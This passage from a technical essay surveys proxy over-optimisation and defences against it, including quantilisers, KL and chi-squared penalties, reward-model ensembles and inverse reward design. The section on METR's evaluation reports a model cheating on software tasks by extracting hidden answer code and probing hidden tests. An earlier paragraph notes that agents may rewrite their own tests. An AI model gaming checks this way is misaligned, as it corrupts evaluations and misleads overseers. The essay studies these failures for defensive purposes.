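The risk is greatest when the designer can't test anything until the search is over. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods for this situation, which is common in protein and materials design. The basic method trains a neural network on past results, then changes a design step by step in whichever direction most increases the predicted score. After enough steps, the design may be so unlike anything in the data that the prediction can be badly wrong. Proteins are especially difficult because changing a single amino acid can abruptly alter their properties, so even a design close to a known one can perform badly.

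Good average accuracy does little to protect against over-optimisation. In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) trained 432 surrogates on three design tasks from machine learning for which they knew the true value of every candidate. In one of six test conditions, the rank correlation between a surrogate's R², the usual measure of accuracy, and the regret from trusting its choices was only 0.33. Regret depends on the few candidates that the surrogate ranks highest, which have little effect on its average accuracy.

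Ma and Zhao also cite a disputed case from materials science. A machine-learning project ranked millions of possible crystals by predicted stability, and researchers running an autonomous laboratory guided by the rankings reported that it made dozens of new compounds within weeks. Ma and Zhao, who give only the critics' side, say that independent researchers re-examined the evidence and concluded that most of these compounds were misidentified or already known.

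If the critics are right, the laboratory's score would have counted the wrong things as successes, but this is not clear evidence that the search exploited errors in the stability predictions. Misidentifying a product is an error in measuring the result, and a compound that is already known may still be stable.

### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Programmers can often replace a reward model with automatic tests. A language model keeps writing programs until one passes. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied what happens when the tests accept some wrong programs.

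On a given task, let c be the probability that an attempt is correct and passes, and f the probability that it is wrong and passes. The search stops at the first program that passes, so with unlimited attempts the chance of ending with a correct one is

c / (c + f)

If c is 30% and f is 10%, this is 75%. Further attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but they don't make a passing program more likely to be correct. The weaker model therefore can't match a stronger model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt, however many attempts it makes.

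Stroebl and colleagues measured how often wrong programs pass imperfect tests, using two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the checker and a much larger set of hidden tests to decide which programs were really correct. Weaker models more often produced wrong programs that passed the original tests. Some of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Much of the effect came from tasks with especially poor tests.

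They also calculated how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does harm. Consider an equal mix of easy tasks, with the probabilities above, and hard tasks where c is 1% and f is 2%. A correct program is worth 1 and a wrong one costs 1:

| Maximum attempts | Average value, easy tasks | Average value, hard tasks | Average value, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.01 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.49 | −0.06 | 0.21 |
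| Unlimited | 0.50 | −0.33 | 0.08 |

The best limit here is seven attempts. By then, the model has found a passing program for nearly all the easy tasks, and further attempts would mostly add wrong answers to hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts on HumanEval was often below 10, even if computing cost nothing. For some weak models, it was best to make no attempts at all when the penalty for errors was high enough. Without that penalty, more attempts would never make the result worse, so this curve turns down because errors are penalised, which is not why Gao and colleagues' curves do.

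A checker that never accepts a wrong answer would remove the ceiling. Stroebl and colleagues give the example of software that verifies mathematical proofs. An imperfect checker can do more harm in training than in repeated sampling, because the model can learn to produce wrong answers that pass. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this can happen. A checker that scores only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as sound reasoning, and an agent with access to its own tests may rewrite them.

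### When cheating changes the measurement

Flawed checks also make it harder to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, with length measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often, as far as METR could detect, than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate programs designed to reveal the hidden tests. The estimate depended mostly on how METR treated these attempts:

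| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but that may underestimate the model if it could have solved some of the tasks honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as successes measures the model's ability to get a passing score instead of its ability to do the task. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would inflate all three figures.

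METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI shared. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

METR tested one model and did not vary the optimisation pressure, so we can't tell from these figures whether further training would widen the gap. METR also believes the wording of the instructions can affect the rate of cheating.

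## Choosing cautiously against a flawed score

A chemist who suspects that a by-product inflates the readings, but has no better detector, can still use the readings more cautiously. The simplest way is to search less hard. The chemist can also penalise options for uncertainty, or look for one that would be acceptable under any plausible goal. Each rule accepts a lower score in exchange for protection against some kinds of error, but none protects against them all.

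### Stopping early and penalising divergence

Early stopping means ending the optimisation before the proxy reaches its maximum. A developer who can occasionally measure the goal can keep the version that did best on it. Otherwise the developer has to guess where to stop, and stopping too early often loses little. On Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at about 150 candidates, but six candidates already give about three quarters of the peak gain. Past the peak, the score doesn't fall back to that level until about 22,000 candidates.

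In reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the average score instead:

average score − τ × KL divergence from the starting model

The weight τ sets how heavy the penalty is. The best solution multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(score/τ), then rescales the results to sum to one. With τ = 0.5, if one output scores one point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4.

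This works only if the average of exp(score/τ) is finite. When scores have a heavy upper tail, this average is infinite and the penalised objective has no maximum, because the model can always do better by moving a little probability to a more extreme score. Kwa and colleagues note that the result then depends on how training proceeds.

Many developers adjust τ during training to keep the divergence near a target. Kwa and colleagues think this would probably fail too if errors are heavy-tailed. They imagine a model that can change the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme each exploit is. More extreme exploits increase the divergence, so to stay at the target the model has to exploit less often or give up some quality. Once the average score is high, the model loses less by giving up quality.

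They also looked for such exploits in an open reward model, using an algorithm that searches for high-scoring text. The best text it found scored about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, but the starting model had almost no chance of writing it. Training the model to produce this text 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average score by only 0.02, so a KL penalty would easily prevent it. However, the search may have missed worse exploits.

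A developer can avoid the heavy-tail problem by capping the score. Researchers who train agents on Atari games often limit each reward to between −1 and 1. But a cap misspecifies the objective when extreme outcomes matter. In Kwa and colleagues' example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

A cap also can't separate a faulty reading from a very good option. Suppose, as before, that one option in 1,000 makes the instrument read 100, and that the chemist caps all readings at 3. The faulty options then tie with the 0.135% of options whose true value is above 3. A random choice among the tied options has a 57% chance of picking one of these good options.

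### Quantilisers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, a rule that chooses at random among high-scoring options. It starts with a trusted distribution D over actions, such as the actions a competent person might take. It ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their probabilities under D. With q = 1 it imitates D, and as q approaches zero it approaches choosing the highest-scoring action possible under D.

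*New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of a system designed to cure cancer. Such a system could reduce cancer rates by spreading another terminal illness. If D gives this plan a very low probability, a quantiliser is unlikely to choose it, however high its score.

The main result limits the harm that the score leaves out. Let h(a) be the unscored harm from action a, which is zero or more. The quantiliser discards everything outside the top fraction q and multiplies the remaining probabilities by 1/q so that they sum to one. An action on the boundary gets less than that. Each action's new probability Q(a) is therefore at most D(a)/q, and

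expected harm = Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) h(a)

The sum on the right is the expected harm under D, so the quantiliser increases expected harm by a factor of at most 1/q.

Suppose D has a 0.1% chance of an action that causes a loss of 1,000. The expected harm under D is 1, so with q = 0.1 it is at most 10. It reaches 10 only if all the harmful actions are in the top tenth, where they make up 1% of the probability. If the scores under D are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the trade-off is as follows:

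| q | Average score | Highest possible expected harm | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 10 | 85 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 100 | −0.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 1,000 | −900 |

The best guarantee is about 86, at q = 0.14. If the expected harm under D were 10 instead of 1, the best q would be 0.45, so the user needs a rough idea of how dangerous the trusted actions already are.

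Best-of-n has a similar limit. It can choose an action a only if a is among the n draws, which has a probability of at most n × D(a). Best-of-10 therefore also increases expected harm by a factor of at most 10, but its average score in this example is 91, compared with 95 for the quantiliser. Taylor proved that no other rule with the same limit on harm gets a higher average score than the quantiliser.

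The difference is larger for the instrument with the stuck reading. Best-of-n does best with about 130 options, where its average goal is about 2.3. With 10,000 options, that average falls to zero. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 picks a faulty option only 10% of the time, so its average goal is 2.4, and screening more options doesn't reduce that average.

### When quantilisers fail

The bound assumes that the unscored effects are all harmful. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends it to unscored benefits of up to c per action. If the unscored effects under D average at least −k, those of the quantiliser average at least

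−k/q − (1/q − 1)c

With k = 1 and q = 0.1, this is −10 when c = 0, but −100 when c = 10. Unscored benefits weaken the guarantee because they can offset large harms in the average. Most of the trusted actions might bring an unscored benefit of 10, while the few with the highest scores cause large harm.

Carey shows that if unscored benefits have no upper limit but losses can't exceed some amount, the best guarantee comes from either full optimisation or pure imitation. If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

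MIRI also reports that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. If a quantiliser with q = 0.1 makes ten decisions separately, a particular sequence of ten actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under D, so the limit on harm is useless. Ranking whole plans instead of single actions avoids this, but requires D to be a distribution over whole plans.

Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated games, using human demonstrations as the trusted distribution. In one, a hopping robot's goal was to move forward without falling, but it was scored on how far it leaned forward at the ankle. Reinforcement learning produced a robot that leaned forward and fell over. Carey trained the quantilisers to imitate only the highest-scoring demonstrations, and in all three games they achieved more of the goal than reinforcement learning did.

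The quantilisers did less well against plain imitation, which copies all the demonstrations. Imitating only the top 1% clearly helped the hopping robot, but in the other two games the quantilisers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. One of those was a pinball game, the only task of the three where the theoretical guarantee applied. The top 1% of its 380 recorded games is about four games, which may be too few to learn from.

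### Tuning best-of-n

Two papers from 2025 try to make best-of-n safer for language models. One, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, recommends hedging, which means optimising the proxy less than fully because it may be wrong. Its method, HedgeTune, finds the setting, such as the number of candidates, that should best serve the true goal. The paper also introduces Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates and closely approximates the solution to the KL-penalised objective when proxy scores are evenly distributed. The paper reports that hedging clearly beat standard best-of-n with little extra computation.

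To choose n, the developer needs to know how the goal varies with the proxy. Let u be a candidate's rank on the proxy, from 0 to 1, and t(u) the average goal at that rank. The average goal of best-of-n is then

∫ t(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1

Suppose that t(u) = u for most candidates, but that the top 1% score well because of flaws in the proxy and are worth nothing. The integral is then n/(n + 1) × 0.99ⁿ⁺¹. It peaks at 0.81 with 9 or 10 candidates and falls to 0.36 with 100. A developer who measured the goal for 200 random candidates would see only about two from the top 1%, which is very little evidence about the part of the curve that matters most.

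### Pessimism when choosing an answer

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, argue that tuning n isn't enough, because n does two jobs. A large n is necessary to find rare good answers, but it also gives the search more chances to find errors in the reward model. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, uses a separate parameter τ for caution:

1. Draw N answers and score each one with the reward model.
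2. Give each answer the weight w = max(0, (score − λ)/τ), choosing λ so that the weights average 1.
3. Go through the answers in random order, accept each with probability w/M, where M is the largest weight possible, and return the first one accepted.

Suppose a model gives five answers equally often, with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. With τ = 0.2, λ is 0.467, and the method returns the answers scoring 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 about 13%, 33% and 53% of the time. With τ = 0.1, it returns only the answers scoring 0.8 and 1.0, 30% and 70% of the time. Best-of-n would almost always return the highest-scoring answer for large n. If scores run from 0 to R, this method can't make any answer more than about 1 + R/τ times as likely as it was under the original model, however many answers it draws.

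These weights maximise the average score minus τ times half the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (w − 1)² under the starting model. Here w is the factor by which an answer's probability has changed. This penalty is useful because it directly limits how much the reward model's errors can matter. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

average error after optimising ≤ √(average of w² × average squared error before)

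If the average of w² is 4 and the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers is 0.1, its average error on the chosen answers is at most 0.2.

The chi-squared penalty also limits extreme changes that a KL penalty allows. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, moving one output in 100,000 above a score of a million gave the same gain as moving 1% above 1,000, with far less KL divergence. The chi-squared divergence is about 100 million for the first change and 100,000 for the second, so the more extreme change gets the larger penalty. This works only if the scores have finite variance under the starting model. With even heavier tails, the average score can still rise without limit while the penalty stays small.

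Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a loss smaller than about a quarter of √(C × ε²), where ε² is the reward model's average squared error. C is the average factor by which the ideal policy's answers are more likely under that policy than under the starting model, so it is large when the starting model rarely gives good answers. For example, if a quarter of the starting model's answers are correct and the ideal policy picks among them at random, C is 4. With a well-chosen τ, their method matches this limit up to a constant factor. If ε falls by a factor of 1,000, the method's guaranteed loss falls by a factor of about 1,000, while the guaranteed loss of best-of-n, with the best choice of n, falls by a factor of about 100.

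In practice, the gains depended heavily on the reward model. The table shows the percentage change in a small language model's accuracy on elementary maths problems, with best-of-n drawing 8,192 answers:

| Reward model | Pessimistic method | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | +0.9 | −5.6 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +5.6 | +4.1 |
| Llama, 3 billion | +12.0 | +12.1 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +12.4 | +13.1 |

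The pessimistic method prevented a loss with the weakest reward model but gained nothing with the strongest two. On harder maths and science questions, it did better on average, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also gave it an advantage, because Huang and colleagues used the best value of τ but didn't choose the best n for best-of-n. They suspect that best-of-n does well on these tasks because answers are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is nearly optimal in that case.

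### Lower confidence bounds

These methods limit how far the search moves from trusted options, but they don't account for how uncertain the prediction is for each one. A surrogate with error bars estimates that uncertainty. The chemist can then do what SafeOpt does at the end of a search and pick the setting with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the prediction minus κ standard deviations. This is the opposite of the upper-confidence rule for choosing trials. Kim and colleagues explain the difference by whether the user can still collect data. A user with trials left should try uncertain settings to reduce the uncertainty, while a user making a final choice from a fixed dataset should usually avoid them.

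In the two-trial example with κ = 2, the lower bounds are −0.39 at x = 1, 1.0 at x = 2 and −1.0 at x = 3. The chemist would therefore choose x = 2, which has been measured. If the surrogate wrongly used a length scale of 4 instead of 1, it would predict 1.14 ± 0.12 at x = 3. The chemist would still choose x = 2 with κ = 2, but with κ = 1 they would switch to x = 3, where the correct model predicts an average of only 0.58. Because the error bar is too narrow, the lower bound prevents this mistake only when κ is large enough.

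If the surrogate is right, this caution can lower the average yield. Suppose one setting has a predicted yield of 80 ± 2% and another 84 ± 8%. With κ = 1, the lower bounds are 78 and 76, so the chemist picks the first setting and gets a yield 4 points lower on average. A chemist who cares only about average yield and trusts the error bars should use the posterior mean, which already accounts for the effect of picking the setting that looks best. The lower bound makes sense when a bad result would be especially damaging, or when the surrogate itself may be wrong.

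Choosing the setting with the highest lower bound does not correct for the by-product's effect on the reading. Repeated runs at a setting that produces a lot of by-product shrink the error bar around the inflated reading, so the lower bound there rises.

### Surrogates trained to be conservative

A neural network gives no error bars by default. In 2021, Brandon Trabucco and colleagues introduced conservative objective models, which build the caution into the network's training. The training loss is

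½ × average of (f(x) − y)² + α × (average f(x′) − average f(x))

The first term fits the prediction f(x) to the measured result y. For the second, the method starts from each design x in the data and takes several steps, each in the direction that most raises the prediction, to reach a point x′. A search would exploit designs like x′, so the second term lowers the predictions there relative to those for the known designs, with α setting how strongly.

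For example, if the surrogate is a straight line, f(x) = wx, steps of total size η move each design by ηw and raise its prediction by ηw². The second term is therefore αηw², a penalty on steep slopes. If the data alone favour a slope of 2, the inputs have mean zero and variance 1, and αη = 0.5, the trained slope is 1. The surrogate then predicts improvement in the same direction but half as much, even where a slope of 2 was correct.

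For a flexible network, the penalty mainly affects predictions where the search is likely to go, and can leave the rest almost unchanged. The user has to choose α and the number of steps without being able to test the resulting designs. If α is too small, the search can still find an exaggerated prediction, and if α is too large, the method may recommend a design barely different from the best known one. A single α also can't be right everywhere, because a design far from the known ones may be good.

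### Limits on how far a molecule may stray

Molecule designers often have a separate model for each property they want, and each model is reliable only near its own training data. They could require every candidate to resemble every model's training molecules, but strict similarity requirements may leave almost no candidates. DyRAMO, which Tatsuya Yoshizawa and colleagues published in 2025, uses Bayesian optimisation to set how strict these requirements are.

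In DyRAMO, each limit sets how similar a candidate molecule must be to the nearest molecule in a property model's training data. A generator designs molecules under a given set of limits, and any candidate that breaks a limit scores zero. The method then rates the set on both the strictness of its limits and the predicted quality of the best molecules. Bayesian optimisation uses these ratings to pick the next set. Rating each set takes a complete run of the generator, which is slow enough to make an efficient search worthwhile.

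Yoshizawa and colleagues tested DyRAMO on designing inhibitors of EGFR, a protein that cancer drugs target. They also wanted the molecules to pass through cell membranes and not break down too quickly in the body. DyRAMO found molecules with high predicted values within the limits, including an approved drug. Finding a known drug is encouraging, though a search that has to stay close to known molecules is more likely to rediscover one.

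The outer search also maximises a proxy, because its rating includes the predicted quality of the molecules. If one model greatly overestimates a group of molecules, the search may loosen that model's limit to reach them. Similarity is also only a rough guide to reliability, since a small chemical change can have a large effect. A property without a model, such as whether anyone can make the molecule, doesn't affect the limits.

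### Ensembles of reward models

A developer can estimate a reward model's uncertainty by training several models and comparing their scores. In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues tested three ways to combine them in an experiment like Gao and colleagues', with a larger gold model in place of people. The simplest was to average the scores. Worst-case optimisation used the lowest score, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation used

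average score − λ × variance of the scores

Suppose five models score an answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and −3. The average is 1 and the variance is 4. Subtracting λ times the variance from the average, with λ = 0.1, gives the answer a score of 0.6. The worst-case rule uses the lowest score, −3.

Coste and colleagues trained the models on clean comparisons and on data with 25% of the labels wrong. With best-of-n, the two cautious rules nearly eliminated over-optimisation and improved performance by up to 70% over a single model. In reinforcement learning, they reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty.

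In the same year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion. They tested ensembles of reward models that differed only in their random seed for fine-tuning, and ensembles whose members were also pretrained separately. Both kinds worked better than a single reward model, and the separately pretrained ensembles worked best. But neither kind eliminated over-optimisation, because sometimes all the members made similar mistakes.

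A simple example shows why these mistakes survive. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, both with a standard deviation of 1. A single model's error then has a standard deviation of 1.41. Averaging five models reduces this to 1.10, but even averaging infinitely many would leave 1.0, because the shared part remains. Disagreement between models reflects only the individual parts, so if all five overrate long answers by 3 points, neither the variance penalty nor the lowest score removes the extra points.

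The two studies measured different things, so their results don't conflict. Coste and colleagues measured how well the ensemble reproduced a gold model's preferences. Such a test can't detect answers that both the gold model and the ensemble overrate. Training the ensemble's members on different data may help, but if every human rater prefers confident answers, every member will learn that preference.

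### Planning for the worst correlated goal

In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a way to use a known correlation between the proxy and the goal. They call a proxy r-correlated if it has correlation r with the goal across the situations and actions a trusted reference policy produces. Such a proxy can still be completely wrong in situations the reference policy never reaches. They define reward hacking as optimising an r-correlated proxy and ending up with less of the goal than the reference policy achieves.

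Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst result that this correlation allows. Their bound follows from splitting the goal into two parts. Measure the proxy P and the goal G in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. Then

G = rP + √(1 − r²) Z

where Z is the part of the goal that is uncorrelated with the proxy. Suppose a new policy raises the average proxy by g, with a chi-squared divergence of χ² from the reference policy. Raising the proxy accounts for g² of this divergence. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the rest can lower the average of Z by at most √(χ² − g²). The change in the goal is therefore at least

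rg − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

For example, with r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the goal improves by at least 0.2 if the divergence is 2, but could fall by 0.4 if the divergence is 5. With r = 0.4 and the same proxy gain, the goal could fall by 0.5 even at a divergence of 2. Of two policies with the same proxy gain, the one that makes fewer changes that don't help the proxy is therefore safer.

Laidlaw and colleagues' method, ORPO, maximises the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Liu and colleagues instead maximise the bound above, which subtracts g² from the divergence and so doesn't penalise changes needed to raise the proxy. The bound also penalises the remaining changes more heavily when the correlation is weak. With r = 0.4, the penalty's weight relative to the proxy is 2.3, compared with 0.9 for ORPO.

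If the goal is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and braking in traffic control, another version is limited to goals of that form. This rules out implausible worst cases and lets the designer see which feature weights would do the most damage.

Liu and colleagues tested these methods on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a plant-watering game, and on training a language model. They report that their policies did better than ORPO under the worst-case goal and remained competitive on the actual one. The version with known features lost some of its advantage when the true goal included features it hadn't seen in training. In the language-model test, a model with 70 million parameters served as the proxy and a model with 8 billion represented the true goal. An ensemble of reward models improved only modestly on the reference policy in this test, and its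 worst-case result was lower than the new method's.

The new method optimises worst-case performance, so an advantage there is less impressive than an advantage on the actual goal. The worst-case figures also leave out episodes in which a policy reached situations that the reference policy never visited. The correlation does not cover these situations, so the proxy could be most wrong there. Liu and colleagues report separately how often each policy reached such situations.

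Both methods calculate the divergence by training a network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO's original version trained this network too little, so the policy still entered unfamiliar situations. Training the network more made ORPO noticeably more robust. In the pandemic and insulin tests, the network flagged no unfamiliar situations for any policy, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed some.

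The user also has to supply r. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it. In their tests, they tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case result. Estimating r directly would require measuring the goal for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour.

### What each rule needs and what it costs

Every rule needs some information besides the score, whether that is a trusted distribution, reliable error bars or a few measurements of the goal. The rules also tend to reject a truly excellent option if it is unlike anything in the data.

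| Rule | What the user has to know | What it costs | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Roughly where the goal peaks | Gains beyond the stopping point | A proxy that misleads from the start |
| KL penalty | A starting model and a suitable τ | Rare good outputs | Heavy-tailed errors, or errors linked to the goal |
| Quantiliser | A trusted distribution and its expected harm | Score given up by choosing at random | Harmful trusted actions, hidden benefits that mask harm, or many separate decisions |
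| Tuned best-of-n | How the goal varies with the proxy's ranking | Goal measurements, and good answers not drawn | Exploits too rare to appear in those measurements |
| Chi-squared pessimism | The starting model and a suitable τ | Rare good answers, and more computation | Large reward-model errors on ordinary answers |
| Lower confidence bound | Reliable error bars | Average score, if the surrogate is right | Narrow error bars, or any specification error |
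| Conservative model | A suitable α and number of steps | Distant good designs | Exaggerated predictions that training didn't lower |
| DyRAMO | A useful measure of similarity | Unfamiliar good molecules | Abrupt changes in a property, or a missing property |
| Ensemble | Several models that make different mistakes | Training and running every model | Errors that all members share |
| Correlated-proxy methods | A reference policy and the correlation r | Gains that require unfamiliar behaviour | An overestimated r, or unfamiliar situations the network misses |

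The chemist's example had an estimation error of 7 points and a specification error of 6. A lower confidence bound or an ensemble of surrogates trained on different runs could help with the estimation error, but neither would help with the specification error. For that, the chemist could use a quantiliser with established recipes as the trusted distribution. If by-product adds 2 points to the reading on average across those recipes and never lowers it, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 would limit the average inflation to 4 points. With q = 0.1 the limit would be 20 points, more than the 6 the chemist is trying to avoid.

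## Treating the objective itself as uncertain

The cautious rules so far take the score as given and limit how hard or how far the search optimises it. Another proposal is to treat the score as possibly wrong. The chemist would then use a probability distribution over possible goals, much as the surrogate is a distribution over possible curves, and update it as evidence about the right goal comes in.

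People can supply that evidence, but more reactor readings can't. A customer can say which of two batches is better, and the objective someone wrote for the project is also a clue to what they wanted.

### Learning from comparisons

Preferential Bayesian optimisation looks for the option a person likes best by asking about pairs of options, or duels. *Efficient Exploration in Binary and Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2021) notes that people often find comparing easier than rating. It gives each option a hidden value f(x) and models the answer to a duel as

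P(x beats x′) = Φ(f(x) − f(x′))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two equally good options each win half the time, and an option that is better by 1 wins 84% of the time.

A Gaussian process for f also gives one for the difference f(x) − f(x′). Its mean is m(x) − m(x′), and the covariance between a duel of x against x′ and a duel of z against z′ combines four kernel values:

k(x, z) − k(x, z′) − k(x′, z) + k(x′, z′)

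A duel returns a winner instead of a number, so the posterior is no longer exactly normal and the software has to approximate it.

Suppose the chemist in the two-trial example had no measurements, but a customer had compared the products from x = 0 and x = 2 and preferred the one from x = 2. With the same kernel and a prior mean of 0, the predicted value becomes 0.42 at x = 2, −0.42 at x = 0 and 0.29 at x = 3. It stays at 0 at x = 1, because that setting is equally similar to the preferred setting and the rejected one. Duels give information only about differences in value, so a customer who would refuse to buy either product could give the same answer.

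An acquisition rule picks the next duel, a comparison between two options. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2017) reports that expected improvement is simple to extend to duels and sometimes effective, but may exploit too much. The paper models the preference between pairs of options directly and uses this model to choose the most relevant duels. *DT-PBO* (2025) introduces a tree-based surrogate meant to be easier for people to interpret.

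People's answers contain errors. *PABBO* (2025) assumes that the person perceives each option's value with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. The person then picks the better option with probability Φ(gap/(√2 σ)), where the gap is the difference in true value between the two options. If the gap and σ are both 0.5, the person answers correctly 76% of the time, and the majority of nine independent answers is correct 96% of the time.

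This noise model doesn't cover recurring errors. If a customer judges purity by colour and one by-product is colourless, the customer will keep preferring contaminated batches that look clean. The surrogate is fitted to these choices as if they showed a real preference, and more duels reduce its uncertainty. Comparisons therefore reduce specification error only as far as the person can perceive what they care about.

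### A written objective as evidence

A written objective also contains information about the goal, even if the objective is wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that has to cross grass and dirt. She doesn't think about lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it. A robot that optimises this reward as written may drive through any lava it meets. Inverse reward design treats the reward as evidence of what Alice wanted in the places she had in mind, which contained no lava.

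The method assumes that Alice is likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she would like in the training environment. Let w be the true weights on features such as steps on grass, w̃ the weights she wrote, and φ̃ the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training. Then

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β wᵀφ̃)

The product wᵀφ̃ is the true value of that behaviour, and β describes how good Alice is at writing rewards. Bayes' theorem gives

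P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z(w)

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written.

Suppose she had only two rewards to choose from, one that keeps the robot on the path and one that lets it cut across the grass. If she dislikes grass, staying on the path is worth 2 more to her, and if she doesn't mind it, the shortcut is worth 1 more. With β = 1, she writes the path reward with probability 88% in the first case and 27% in the second. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, seeing that she wrote the path reward raises the probability that she dislikes grass to 77%. With β = 3, that probability is 95%.

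Unlike the grass weight, the lava weight has no effect on the likelihood, because no reward can make the robot step on lava in a training environment without any. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as its prior, which correctly reflects that the robot has learned about grass but not about lava.

These beliefs help only if the robot accounts for the uncertainty when it plans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward is equivalent to planning with the average weights. Suppose the lava weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10, and a shortcut over one lava square saves two steps, each with a reward of −1. The average lava weight is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the worst of a sample of plausible weights.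 With a lava weight of −10, the shortcut would be worth −8, so the robot goes round.

The researchers tested the method on simulated maps with 5% lava, after training on maps with none. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it worked from 50 raw sensor readings with no indicator for lava. All the methods did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that could recognise only dirt, grass and the target, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The researchers supplied the rewards themselves, so the tests don't show whether the model describes the mistakes that real designers make.

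The cautious robot also avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) collects more evidence by having the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments, then infers one reward from all of them. If one environment contains lava, the designer's reward for that environment provides evidence about how to value lava. The paper reports that this method reduced designers' work and gave better results. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) drops the requirement that the true reward be a weighted sum of known features, but still needs a prior over possible rewards.

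### Choosing between three possible goals

The choice between expected value and the worst case arises whenever several goals remain plausible. Suppose someone gives goals A and B a probability of 0.4 each and goal C a probability of 0.2, and has two actions available:

| Action | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C | Expected value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 10 | −30 | 2 | −30 |
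| Modest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The expected value of the bold action is 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, compared with 1 for the modest action, although the bold action would score −30 under goal C. A worst-case rule picks the modest action, which lowers the expected value by 1 and scores 9 less if A or B is the right goal.

The worst-case rule also ignores the probabilities. If goal C had a probability of one in 1,000, the bold action would have an expected value of 9.96, and the rule would still exclude it. Stuart Armstrong's 2021 *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* makes this objection with a more extreme case, in which only one of a vast number of variables matters but a worst-case rule still rules out letting any of them go negative. Armstrong argues that anyone with a good reason for such caution can include it in the probabilities and values instead, and then weigh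 it against other gains. A commenter replied that this approach may fail against an opponent. Someone crossing a minefield may be able to predict where the mines are only by assuming that the enemy chose the worst places.

Another problem with the worst-case rule is that it needs a common zero point for all the goals. Adding 40 to both of goal C's values doesn't change which action is better under goal C, but the worst case becomes 10 for the bold action and 1 for the modest one, so the rule switches to the bold action. The expected values both rise by 8, so their order stays the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the same problem with their robot, and got the best results by setting the zero point at the average behaviour in training.

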